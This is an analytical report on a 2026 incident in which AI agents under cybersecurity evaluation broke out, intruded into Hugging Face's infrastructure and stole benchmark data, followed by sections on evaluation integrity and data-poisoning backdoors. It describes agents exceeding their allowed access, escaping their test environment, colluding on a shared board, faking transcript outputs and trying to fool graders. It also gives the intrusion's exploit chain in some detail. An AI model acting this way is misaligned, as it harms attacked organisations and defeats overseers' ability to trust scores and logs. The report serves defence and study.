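The usual control at this stage is to revoke a credential as soon as it appears in public. That would have slowed these agents down, but anyone can register with Hugging Face and upload a dataset, so a human attacker could have opened a new account.

At 04:35 on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded an HDF5 dataset. Three minutes later, Hugging Face's dataset viewer received a request for the first rows, and a data worker opened the dataset. HDF5 allows references to outside data, and the dataset used this feature to point to a file on the worker's machine. The worker returned that file's contents as rows, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. By 05:04 the credentials were on the agents' message board.

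The preview had exposed the secrets, and no foreign program had yet run. Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian quotes at length in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, adds that the preview exposed the worker's source code. The agents could then read exactly how the worker handled datasets.

A loader that refused references to outside files would have prevented this. The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* reports that Hugging Face has since changed how its software handles them. Opening untrusted files in a process without credentials would also protect against attacks that use other features. Later that day, an agent used a different HDF5 technique to make a worker return a small piece of nearby memory. Refusing outside references alone would probably not have stopped that, but the leak would have done little harm if the worker's memory had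 held no secrets.

### The configuration field that ran as code

The second weakness was in a dataset's configuration. A dataset can consist largely of a description of where the loader can find each piece of data. Instead of listing thousands of similar locations, its owner can use templates, which are pieces of text with blanks for the software to fill in. Many template languages can also do calculations and call functions, so software that accepts templates from strangers has to limit what those templates can do.

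Hugging Face's loader did not limit what a template could do, so whoever wrote the description could include one that ran commands on the worker. Unit 42 found much the same mistake in NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok, where text meant to describe a model could call any function. The usual safeguard is to treat the field as plain text or to evaluate it in a restricted mode that cannot reach the rest of the machine.

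An agent first confirmed, without running a command, that the worker would evaluate the field. An agent then used the weakness to run a command at 16:07 on 11 July, about eleven and a half hours after the first worker returned its secrets. OpenAI describes this as the first known time that one of its agents ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

Both attacks hit the same loader, according to the security software company Elastic's summary of the 27 July timeline. That timeline corrected Hugging Face's first disclosure, which had described both entry points as ways of running code. The disclosure had called the first entry point "a remote-code dataset loader", which sounds like a loading script.

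Before the correction, a laboratory running a similar service might have relied on the first disclosure, searched its pipeline for loading scripts, found none, and left its HDF5 reader unchanged. Hugging Face wrote that disclosure three days after cutting off the intruder and said it was still assessing the damage. Early accounts of an intrusion are often wrong in this way, so defenders should check them again before deciding what to repair.

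### From one worker to several clusters

Code execution gave the agents whatever access the worker had. That evening, an agent installed a small control program on several workers. Every few seconds, the program collected instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Defenders normally block this kind of traffic by restricting outbound connections, but these workers needed access to Hugging Face's own website to function, so a list of permitted websites would have let the traffic through. To stop it, Hugging Face would have had to control which datasets each worker could write to. By the end, the agents had run code on 41 workers.

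The agent also gained root access, or full control, of the machines running the containers, which a program in a container should not have. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the agent obtained tokens belonging to the cluster's storage software, which had permission to start containers anywhere in the cluster. The agent used that permission to start a container with access to the whole disk of the machine it ran on. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time from first foothold to root access at 4 hours and 53 minutes.

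Two ordinary controls were missing. A worker that converts tables does not need the storage software's tokens, so its account should not have been allowed to obtain them. A cluster can also reject any new container that requests control of the machine, and Hugging Face introduced stricter rules of this kind after the intrusion. The workers could also query the cloud provider's internal metadata service, which issues temporary credentials to programs on each machine. Hugging Face lists this exposure among the weaknesses, and administrators can block access to the service.

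The agents meanwhile read the cluster's stored secrets. A single production object held 136 keys, according to trackr.live. By 19:32 on 11 July, agents had found a key to Hugging Face's code repositories, and by 20:18 they had one for its VPN, the private network that employees use to reach internal systems. Storing these keys separately, so that each program could read only its own, would have made one successful read far less useful to the agents.

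One of the keys belonged to a connector, a tool that Hugging Face's engineers use to manage access to its clusters. The newsletter tl;dr sec notes that the connector relied on a single shared credential, and trackr.live reports that this credential carried full administrator rights. Around midnight, an agent used it to list about 54 destinations and gained administrator-equivalent access. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the agents became administrator on a second cluster less than one second after the first. The same credential worked on both, so this speed had little to do with the agents' skill. If each cluster had had its own credential, with only the rights its users needed, the agents would have had to find a new one for each cluster.

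Early on 12 July, agents started a container with extensive privileges in one connected cluster and, soon after, another container in a second cluster. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and machine-level access across multiple clusters in less than 13 hours.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reduces the escalation to twelve steps. In ten, the agents read something, usually a credential, and in the other two they used what they had read to create a new token. One of the credentials was a database password that never changed. Delinea sells credential management software, so it has a commercial reason to describe the case this way, but OpenAI's list of events supports that description. After 16:07 on 11 July, the agents mostly got further into Hugging Face by using valid keys they should not have been able to read. Hugging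 Face also lists long-lived credentials and overly broad access among the causes. With short-lived credentials, the keys the agents were collecting for later would have expired, but an agent could still have used a key within seconds of reading it.

This list of successful steps makes the intrusion look more orderly than it was. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the timeline, contains 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

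| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and moving into its clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |

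Most of these actions achieved nothing, according to Hugging Face. The agents tested many paths, dropped the ones that failed and later returned to some of them. The failures made it hard for defenders to spot the few actions that worked.

### What the agents copied and changed

Much of what the agents copied related to benchmarks. On 12 July an agent used one of Hugging Face's signing keys to forge a token, and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a benchmark closely connected with ExploitGym. Another agent took a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. A service that signs tokens without revealing the signing key would have made the forgery much harder. Programs would have had to request signatures from the service, which could have refused or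 recorded unusual requests.

Late that evening, agents used the stolen VPN key to connect an outside computer to Hugging Face's internal network. This got them past the network restrictions around its source code, and by 00:50 on 13 July they had downloaded four private code repositories. Requiring an employee to approve each new computer, or accepting only company-managed ones, would have stopped the stolen key from working on its own.

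The agents also changed source code. One modified a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which set off the repository's automatic checks. Those checks ran code from the draft that contacted an outside address. Hugging Face had not applied the ordinary control of requiring a person to approve a change before its automatic checks ran. The change still had to be merged to enter the main version of the code, and the proposal was closed and its branch deleted without a merge or release.

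Hugging Face says that the agents did not affect any public models, Spaces (small web applications that users host on the site) or published packages, and that it checked its container images and packages. However, agents did write to the public site. They used stolen accounts to publish datasets and reused a public dataset repository to store private data. Hugging Face presumably means that they did not alter the material that other people download and rely on. Altering it would not have helped them pass their test.

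It is less clear how much customer data the agents read. Hugging Face originally stated in its timeline that the only customer content accessed was ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions stored in five datasets. In a later version, quoted by Schneier on Security, it wrote only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" with those benchmarks. The agents also read records of searches customers had made through the dataset service. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the five datasets measure how much customer content Hugging Face found the agents had accessed, and are little guide to how far the agents got inside the company.

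OpenAI's report mentions other reads, including ten protected rows from an evaluation dataset and a few rows from a private dataset. An agent then committed the private dataset's rows to a public one. OpenAI does not name the owners, so outsiders can't tell whether all these rows belong to the same five datasets. An owner whose private rows were public for a time might reasonably care more about that than about the total.

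### Model weights

Neither company has reported that the agents stole model weights. Hugging Face says no customer-facing models were affected. OpenAI mentions the weights of its own research models only to explain how it secured them. By 23 July, it had shut down the work involving that family of models and locked their weights. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version. It later moved the weights to restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys.

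This is reassuring, but the agents' goal may explain it better than Hugging Face's defences do. Weights would not have helped them answer ExploitGym, whereas a thief who wanted a particular company's private model would have spent those hours looking for it. The agents had a signing key that let them read a private file in a customer's account, and OpenAI does not say in its report whether the same key would have given them access to private models. In separate activity on 19 July, the agents also became administrators of one of OpenAI's own clusters and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI does not report that they reached any weights there either.

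### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security records, and a combination of suspicious signals revealed the attack. The company cut off access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the first worker had returned its secrets. Its disclosure does not give the time of the first alert. The agents did most of their work on a Saturday and Sunday, and Hugging Face afterwards improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches an engineer within minutes "any day of the week". It therefore probably lacked an on-call engineer who would receive serious alerts straight away at the weekend.

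While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside computer the agents had used as a base. It analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, after commercial models had refused to process the attack material. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Hugging Face could not immediately tell from the logs who was responsible. In its 16 July disclosure, it wrote that it did not know which model had powered the attack and that it had reported the case to law enforcement.

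OpenAI had received warnings of its own. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. The staff on call traced this to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the service that supplied software packages. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this as a failure to act on warnings, which seems fair. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but it resumed testing without understanding why its agents were attacking the service. A rule to stop a test whenever agents attack the test's own infrastructure would have halted the run in June.

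After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asked the company, at that point only as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this question to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research environment, which staff traced to ExploitGym. Nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the address of one of OpenAI's internal services. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the two companies were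 investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that day that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement. Adrien Carreira, an engineer who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had acted with some caution. He may be right about its aim, but Hugging Face still had to treat every machine the agents had reached as compromised.

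### Where the two accounts differ

| Question | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked? | One autonomous agent that used several OpenAI models | Many agents in separate evaluation runs, sharing a message board |
| How did they get information out of the workers? | The HDF5 reference and the configuration template | The same two, and a separate HDF5 technique that returned nearby memory |
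| How many production machines did they control? | Containers spread across eleven machines | Root access on "at least one" |
| How many clusters did they administer? | Two within a second | One, with a privileged container in another |
| What private data did they read? | Five customer datasets and records of searches | Selected rows and archives, with no total |
| How long did it last? | About two and a half days inside Hugging Face, within four and a half days of recovered activity | 11 to 13 July |

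Most of these differences come from what each company could see or chose to count. For instance, "at least one" machine is compatible with eleven, and Hugging Face could better count its own machines. OpenAI's account of the number of attackers is closer to the independent evidence. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, which reviewed the incident alongside OpenAI, counted roughly 700 agents that directly attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Hugging Face mostly saw the results of the agents' work arrive through shared accounts and computers, which would have made many agents look like one.

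OpenAI says in its summary that the agents accessed "limited internal data" at Hugging Face, but in its list of events it describes "large-scale exfiltration" from the company's cloud storage on 13 July, including the full history of one code repository. "Limited" probably means limited compared with what the agents could have taken with the access they had. Even so, the summary alone makes the intrusion seem milder than the listed events support.

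OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report shows that this was true of the activity inside OpenAI on 19 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and OpenAI recognised its part in that intrusion only after comparing credentials with Hugging Face. The statement also presented the case as evidence that models can find new ways into real systems without seeing those systems' source code. Hugging Face's timeline weakens that conclusion, because the agents obtained the worker's source code before they ran their first command on the worker.

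### Repairs at Hugging Face

Hugging Face closed both entry points, rebuilt the machines the agents had taken over, and revoked the credentials it knew they had touched. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their own access tokens.

Hugging Face rebuilt far more machines than those where it had found clear signs of intrusion. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, a figure that comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code across the systems they entered. Because the benchmark is about hacking, this code was hard to tell apart from a real rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine. When engineers were unsure, they rebuilt the machine. This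 was expensive but sensible, because a wrong guess could have left an intruder inside and Hugging Face did not have time to check every suspicious file.

The company could not recover the data that the agents had left elsewhere. In September the Swarm traces researchers found a long trail of shortened web links that agents had created to carry pieces of their programs. By joining the pieces, they reassembled more than 80,000 attack payloads, made up of scripts and data. Some contained Hugging Face keys. The links had been public for over two months. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but not about this list, and said that the contents duplicated material it already had. It confirmed that it had revoked all the keys in July, so they would not have worked for anyone who found them in the meantime.

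## Stolen answers and the integrity of evaluations

Hugging Face made the stolen keys useless by revoking them, but a benchmark's owner can't revoke stolen answers. Once a model has seen the answers, its score no longer shows what it can do unaided, so the owner has to write new tasks or accept uncertainty about the model's results.

A benchmark score is trustworthy only if the answers stayed secret, the model attempted the benchmark's original tasks, and the grader accepted only genuine solutions. If a result looks odd, someone must be able to check it against complete logs of what the model did.

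The integrity of evaluations depends on systems that also handle training data. CyberGym, for example, is a benchmark built from 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects. According to Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, the instructions for a UK government evaluation tool, anyone who runs the benchmark without a local copy downloads the tasks from Hugging Face, 236 gigabytes for the full set. They therefore trust Hugging Face for evaluation tasks just as they would for training text. OpenAI's training and evaluation containers relied on the same internal package store, so a weakness in it threatened both the tasks and the training runs.

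Training with reinforcement learning also needs an automatic grader, which rewards the model's successful attempts at a task. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Rewarding a copied answer in an evaluation makes the score inaccurate, but in training it also makes the model more likely to cheat again.

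### How ExploitGym grades a model

The July agents were being tested on *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a set of 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, the model gets a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to turn them into a working attack. To prove that the attack works, the model must retrieve a "flag", a secret value that it should be able to read only by running code without permission.

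A flag alone does not prove that the model used the assigned flaw. Old software often has several flaws, and the model may have found an easier one. ExploitGym therefore also has an AI judge read the record of the model's work. Wang and colleagues tested two judges on 58 attempts that human experts had labelled. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

The second check makes a large difference to the scores that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. They gave each model two hours per task and turned off the programs' standard defences.

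| Model | Flags captured | Passed both checks | Score from flags alone | Score from both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 25.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 4.0% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags without using the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of ability in its own right, and that is fair, because finding another way in is real hacking. But a grader that checks only the flag would give the same credit to a model that had copied it.

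Some of the tasks may have no solution, because not every flaw can be turned into an attack. Wang and colleagues do not have a worked solution for every task. They point out that this has a benefit, since models are unlikely to have learned the complete solutions in training. The July agents also could not have stolen a full answer key, because none existed.

### The tasks no model could solve

OpenAI found that no model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) across many attempts. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and an agent that keeps working on an impossible task has plenty of time to look for a way around it.

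The number of impossible tasks may be higher. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, cite an estimate by the benchmark's developers that about 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the assigned flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks. If this estimate and OpenAI's count are both right, models had at some point produced "correct" answers to between 70 and 160 tasks that have no proper solution. The models may have used other flaws or cheated. OpenAI's version of the test could not have distinguished between the two, because it left out the AI judge.

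### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In its first public statement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Their theft of two private CyberGym files fits that description, because most of ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection of flaws. However, a CyberGym solution is an input that triggers a flaw, and ExploitGym already gives the model such an input. The files would have helped much more if they also contained records of other models' attempts.

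OpenAI also said at first that the models had taken solutions from Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* notes that Hugging Face later corrected this. Network restrictions had kept the agents out of that database, but the agents got into an internal database belonging to the dataset service, which held the five datasets connected with the benchmarks. Benchmark owners who had marked a dataset as private were therefore relying on the security of the dataset service, which makes previews.

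The agents had also broken into a CyberGym application running on the cloud service Modal. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal said its customer had left open an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code. The agents used the application as a base for attacking Hugging Face, so a poorly protected benchmark helped them reach others' private data.

Wijk and colleagues give a more complicated account of the agents' goals. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. The count of about 700 attacking agents comes from this work.

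Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to calculate the expected flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the AI judge to reject a flag obtained without a proper attack. Many spent the next few days trying to get false results accepted. Some worked on swapping the target program for an easier one, while others tried to alter the records of their work or interfere with the grading. They turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked.

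The investigators used an AI model to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. By the model's labels, 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other models' transcripts. The grader was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate. The grader probably did matter more, but OpenAI's simpler explanation still fits many of the agents. Cotra told Axios, for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that the attack was like students stealing an answer key and then trying to replace the surveillance footage that could expose them.

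OpenAI had not set up the AI judge, so Wijk and colleagues believe that an agent could have passed by calculating its flag and submitting it. They did not carefully examine which cheats the agents used in their final submissions, and many of the most active agents stopped suddenly early on 12 July, probably before submitting anything, so it is unclear how many false passes these runs produced.

Agents had some success in altering records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators examined, contained faked outputs. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the investigators received a different set of records. They had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so they could not address the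 discrepancy. It needs an explanation because a laboratory that doubts a score has little except its logs to check it against.

### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI gave the investigators two days on its premises and later extended this to six. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had already cut off access to it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say they point out in the text every removal that was important to their conclusions.

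The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Nearly all the other agents in the attack had been running the same model. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied but could not rule it out.

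Axios pointed out that the investigation covered a narrow range of dates, even though OpenAI had seen agents misbehaving as early as May, and that it relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt himself half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied on that model.

These problems weaken some findings more than others. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the transcripts they had collected covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Their count of agents is therefore fairly reliable. The findings about motives are less reliable because they depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of long and often cryptic reasoning. The investigation did not cover how the agents learned to behave this way in training, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

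### The replaced benchmark image

OpenAI's report also describes an attack on a benchmark inside its own network. A container starts from an image, a stored copy of the software it will run. Beginning on 9 July, agents replaced a trusted CyberGym image in OpenAI's internal package store with their own image of the same name. They did this so that the evaluation system would use their image to start the program they were supposed to attack. This would have let them run commands in that program's container and complete the task.

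OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement, and says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents try to get modified programs into their tests, but never saw them succeed.

If the evaluation system had used the agents' replacement image, any later test that asked for the trusted image could have received the replacement, including tests of models that were not trying to cheat. Such a model might have made a genuine attack on what looked like the right program, and an AI judge reading the transcript could easily have passed the attempt. The score would then have been wrong even though the model was honest, the judge was working and the logs were complete.

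### Telling a leak from real ability

In a hypothetical example, a model honestly solves 540 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and uses leaked answers to pass another 100 that it could not have solved. The leak raises its score from 60.1% to 71.3%. Chance would not explain the increase, because it usually moves a score of 60% by no more than about three percentage points on a test this long. But a better model could also score 71.3%, so the score alone does not show whether answers leaked.

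Transcripts are the best place to start looking for stolen answers. A model that solved a task normally leaves failed attempts and partial results, while one with a leaked answer may go almost straight to the solution. Someone has to read the transcripts routinely, since the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios. In July, however, agents were learning to fake parts of their transcripts, so the laboratory also needs evidence that the model could not have altered.

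When a model's benchmark score rises, evaluators can check which tasks account for the increase. A model that has really improved will probably gain most on tasks that other models sometimes solve. If a model passed 100 more tasks than before, and 70 of those gains came from the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, a leak or a fooled grader would be more likely. For this reason, a few tasks known to be impossible would be useful in any benchmark, as long as the agents being tested can't get help elsewhere.

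The laboratory can also repeat the test in fresh containers with no network access. If the model found the answers online during the first run, its score should fall back towards 60.1%. If it learned them in training, the score will stay near 71.3%, and the laboratory will need new tasks based on flaws that became public after it finished collecting the training data.

Other benchmarks provide a further check, because a jump of eleven points on ExploitGym alone would be suspicious. Epoch AI lists several independent tests of similar hacking skills, including ExploitBench and the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. CyberGym would be a poor choice for this comparison because it uses so many of the same software flaws as ExploitGym that one leak could raise both scores.

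An inflated score on a test of dangerous abilities should make the laboratory more careful, but it can also hide an increase in those abilities in the next model. If the next model solves 640 tasks without stolen answers, it will also score 71.3%, and the laboratory may conclude that nothing has changed even though the model can do 100 tasks its predecessor could not.

### What the incident cost researchers

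On 20 July OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs and then blocked the test throughout the company, losing one of its ways to measure the ability that had just caused the incident. It did not automatically let lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations resume either.

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Locking away the weights made the model safer but also prevented new experiments on why it had behaved as it did. Researchers on unrelated projects also lost time. OpenAI initially cut off all outside network access for the containers they used, and later removed the package store from the container service. In its first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

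The July scores are also of little use. Some may be too high because of cheating, but others may be too low. Wijk and colleagues found agents that deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some crashed their own runs doing so. Correcting the scores would mean working out what each agent would have done without the message board, so rerunning the whole test would probably be easier.

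The owners of the private CyberGym files have a longer-lasting problem, because after what the agents did with the files, they have to assume that copies exist outside their control. If a laboratory trains a later model on transcripts containing this material, the model may do well on CyberGym without ever having broken into anything.

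## Poisoned training examples and alignment research

In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants examples in training data, and the harm comes later, from the model that learned from them. Leaked benchmark answers, by contrast, can end up in training data by accident.

The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a model with a backdoor has learned a conditional instruction and contains no malicious code, and it behaves normally almost all the time.

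A backdoor is more dangerous in a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands. Suppose a company trains an agent to fix bugs using a public collection of example coding sessions, some of which an attacker has planted. The training runs in a well-isolated container, and nothing suspicious happens. Months later, an engineer asks the agent to work on a project that contains the trigger. The agent writes a harmful command, and the software around it runs the command as it would any other from the agent. The command runs with the engineer's access, which may include source code, cloud storage and credentials.

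A malicious pickle file runs code on the machine that opens it. Poisoned training examples can leave the machine that opens them unharmed but cause code to run on a different one, possibly after the laboratory has deleted the data.

### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published the study on 12 November 2026. It focuses on post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent after it has learned to predict text in pretraining.

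Post-training is an attractive target for attackers because it uses far less data than pretraining and directly shapes what the agent does. Much of that data comes from sources the laboratory does not control. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly let a strong model work on live websites and train a cheaper model on records of that work. Anyone who runs one of those websites can influence what the strong model does there, and so what the cheaper model learns.

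An attacker who poisons a dataset has to guess how the laboratory will clean it and what other data it will add. An attacker who poisons a checkpoint avoids this problem by training the model, testing the backdoor, and uploading the model with the backdoor already working. The upload can be a safetensors file with harmless metadata, so every defence against malicious model files would correctly pass it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that such models also pass standard functional tests, because the backdoor may respond only to rare inputs.

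An attacker who has a model's checkpoint may be able to add a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, could give a capable agent a backdoor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, calls the method Lazarus and confirms that it involves no retraining. Because Lazarus changes finished weights, it doesn't show how much poisoned data an attacker would need.

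In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining text survives later training on clean data. Zhang trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Poisoned material made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. Zhang then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data, and the backdoor survived. The agents behaved normally without the trigger, but the largest ran the planted command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present.

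The attack worked better on the larger models. If those models also trained on more text, the same 0.1% poisoning rate would have exposed them to more poisoned documents, so size alone may not explain the difference.

A share of 0.1% is also larger than it sounds. It would be 23.8 billion of the 23.8 trillion tokens that Reflection used for Beam, and getting that many into a laboratory's data unnoticed would be very hard. Zhang also tried much smaller shares, and the attack still had some success at 0.0005%. The success rate at that share could be far below 92%, though, so the 92% figure should not be quoted for it.

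A backdoor can be in parts of an agent other than its model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, lists adapters (small sets of extra weights), skills (stored instructions for a task), memory entries, and workflows. A backdoor in any of these can stay dormant until the agent receives a certain prompt or reaches a certain stage of its work. A laboratory that replaces a suspect model but keeps the agent's old memory may therefore keep the backdoor.

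### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data, so percentages may be the wrong way to measure this threat. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

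"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (Souly et al., 2025) describes pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with larger models generally getting more text. The training data included poisoned documents meant to teach each model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size.

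Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. Larger models would then be safer, because the attacker would have to plant more. The difference between the two views is easy to see if each poisoned document is, say, 1,000 tokens long:

| Size of the training set | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 0.004% | 6,000 |
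| 260 billion tokens | 0.0001% | 260,000 |

One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so even large amounts of it give the model few examples that would teach it to ignore the trigger.

This limits how much filtering can help. If someone plants 25,000 documents and a filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

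Gibberish was a sensible choice for the experiment because it is harmless and easy to detect, but it also limits the conclusion. Producing nonsense is about the simplest thing a model could learn to do on cue. To run a particular command, an agent has to write it exactly and at a point where the surrounding software will execute it, which may take more examples to learn. Zhang's agents did learn this, but from a training set with a fixed proportion of poisoned data, so that result doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough.

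The models were also small by current standards. Beam has nearly 39 times as many parameters as the largest of them and trained on about 90 times as much text. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant over a wide range, so it is reasonable to worry about larger models, but it isn't known whether 250 would be enough for them.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

A poisoned dataset can go undetected if a laboratory tests it by training a small model on that dataset alone and checking for odd behavior. In experiments on small models, Clarke and colleagues (2026, *Homeopathic Learning*) found that poisoned examples that did little or nothing on their own created a backdoor when clean examples of the same kind were also present.

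Clarke and colleagues used poisoned lists of numbers to try to plant a backdoor that would make a model answer in German. A model fine-tuned only on the poisoned lists never did so. The backdoor appeared when they mixed in clean lists, and it grew stronger as they added more clean lists to the same poisoned ones. When they kept the total number of examples fixed, the effect was strongest for mixtures and almost absent when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

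One suggested explanation uses simple regression, a method of estimating how much each factor contributes to a result. Let *a* be the contribution of the task (writing lists of numbers) and *b* the contribution of the trigger. In the poisoned examples, the task, the trigger and the German trait always occur together, so any values with *a* + *b* = 1 fit the data. Training tends to favour simple solutions, which here means linking German to the task. The trigger then has little effect when it appears in a different task. The clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, so they fit only if *a* = 0. This means *b* = 1, so the model links German to the trigger.

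Clarke and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, but another of their results supports it. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned lists, the effect disappeared.

Diluting a doubtful dataset with trusted data is therefore an unreliable remedy. It could even complete the backdoor, especially if the trusted examples have the same task and format as the poisoned ones. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect but did not remove it. A laboratory that wants to test a dataset should train on the mixture it plans to use. It is still unclear whether the same thing happens in large models, or with behaviours more dangerous than a change of language.

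### Benchmarks that change an agent

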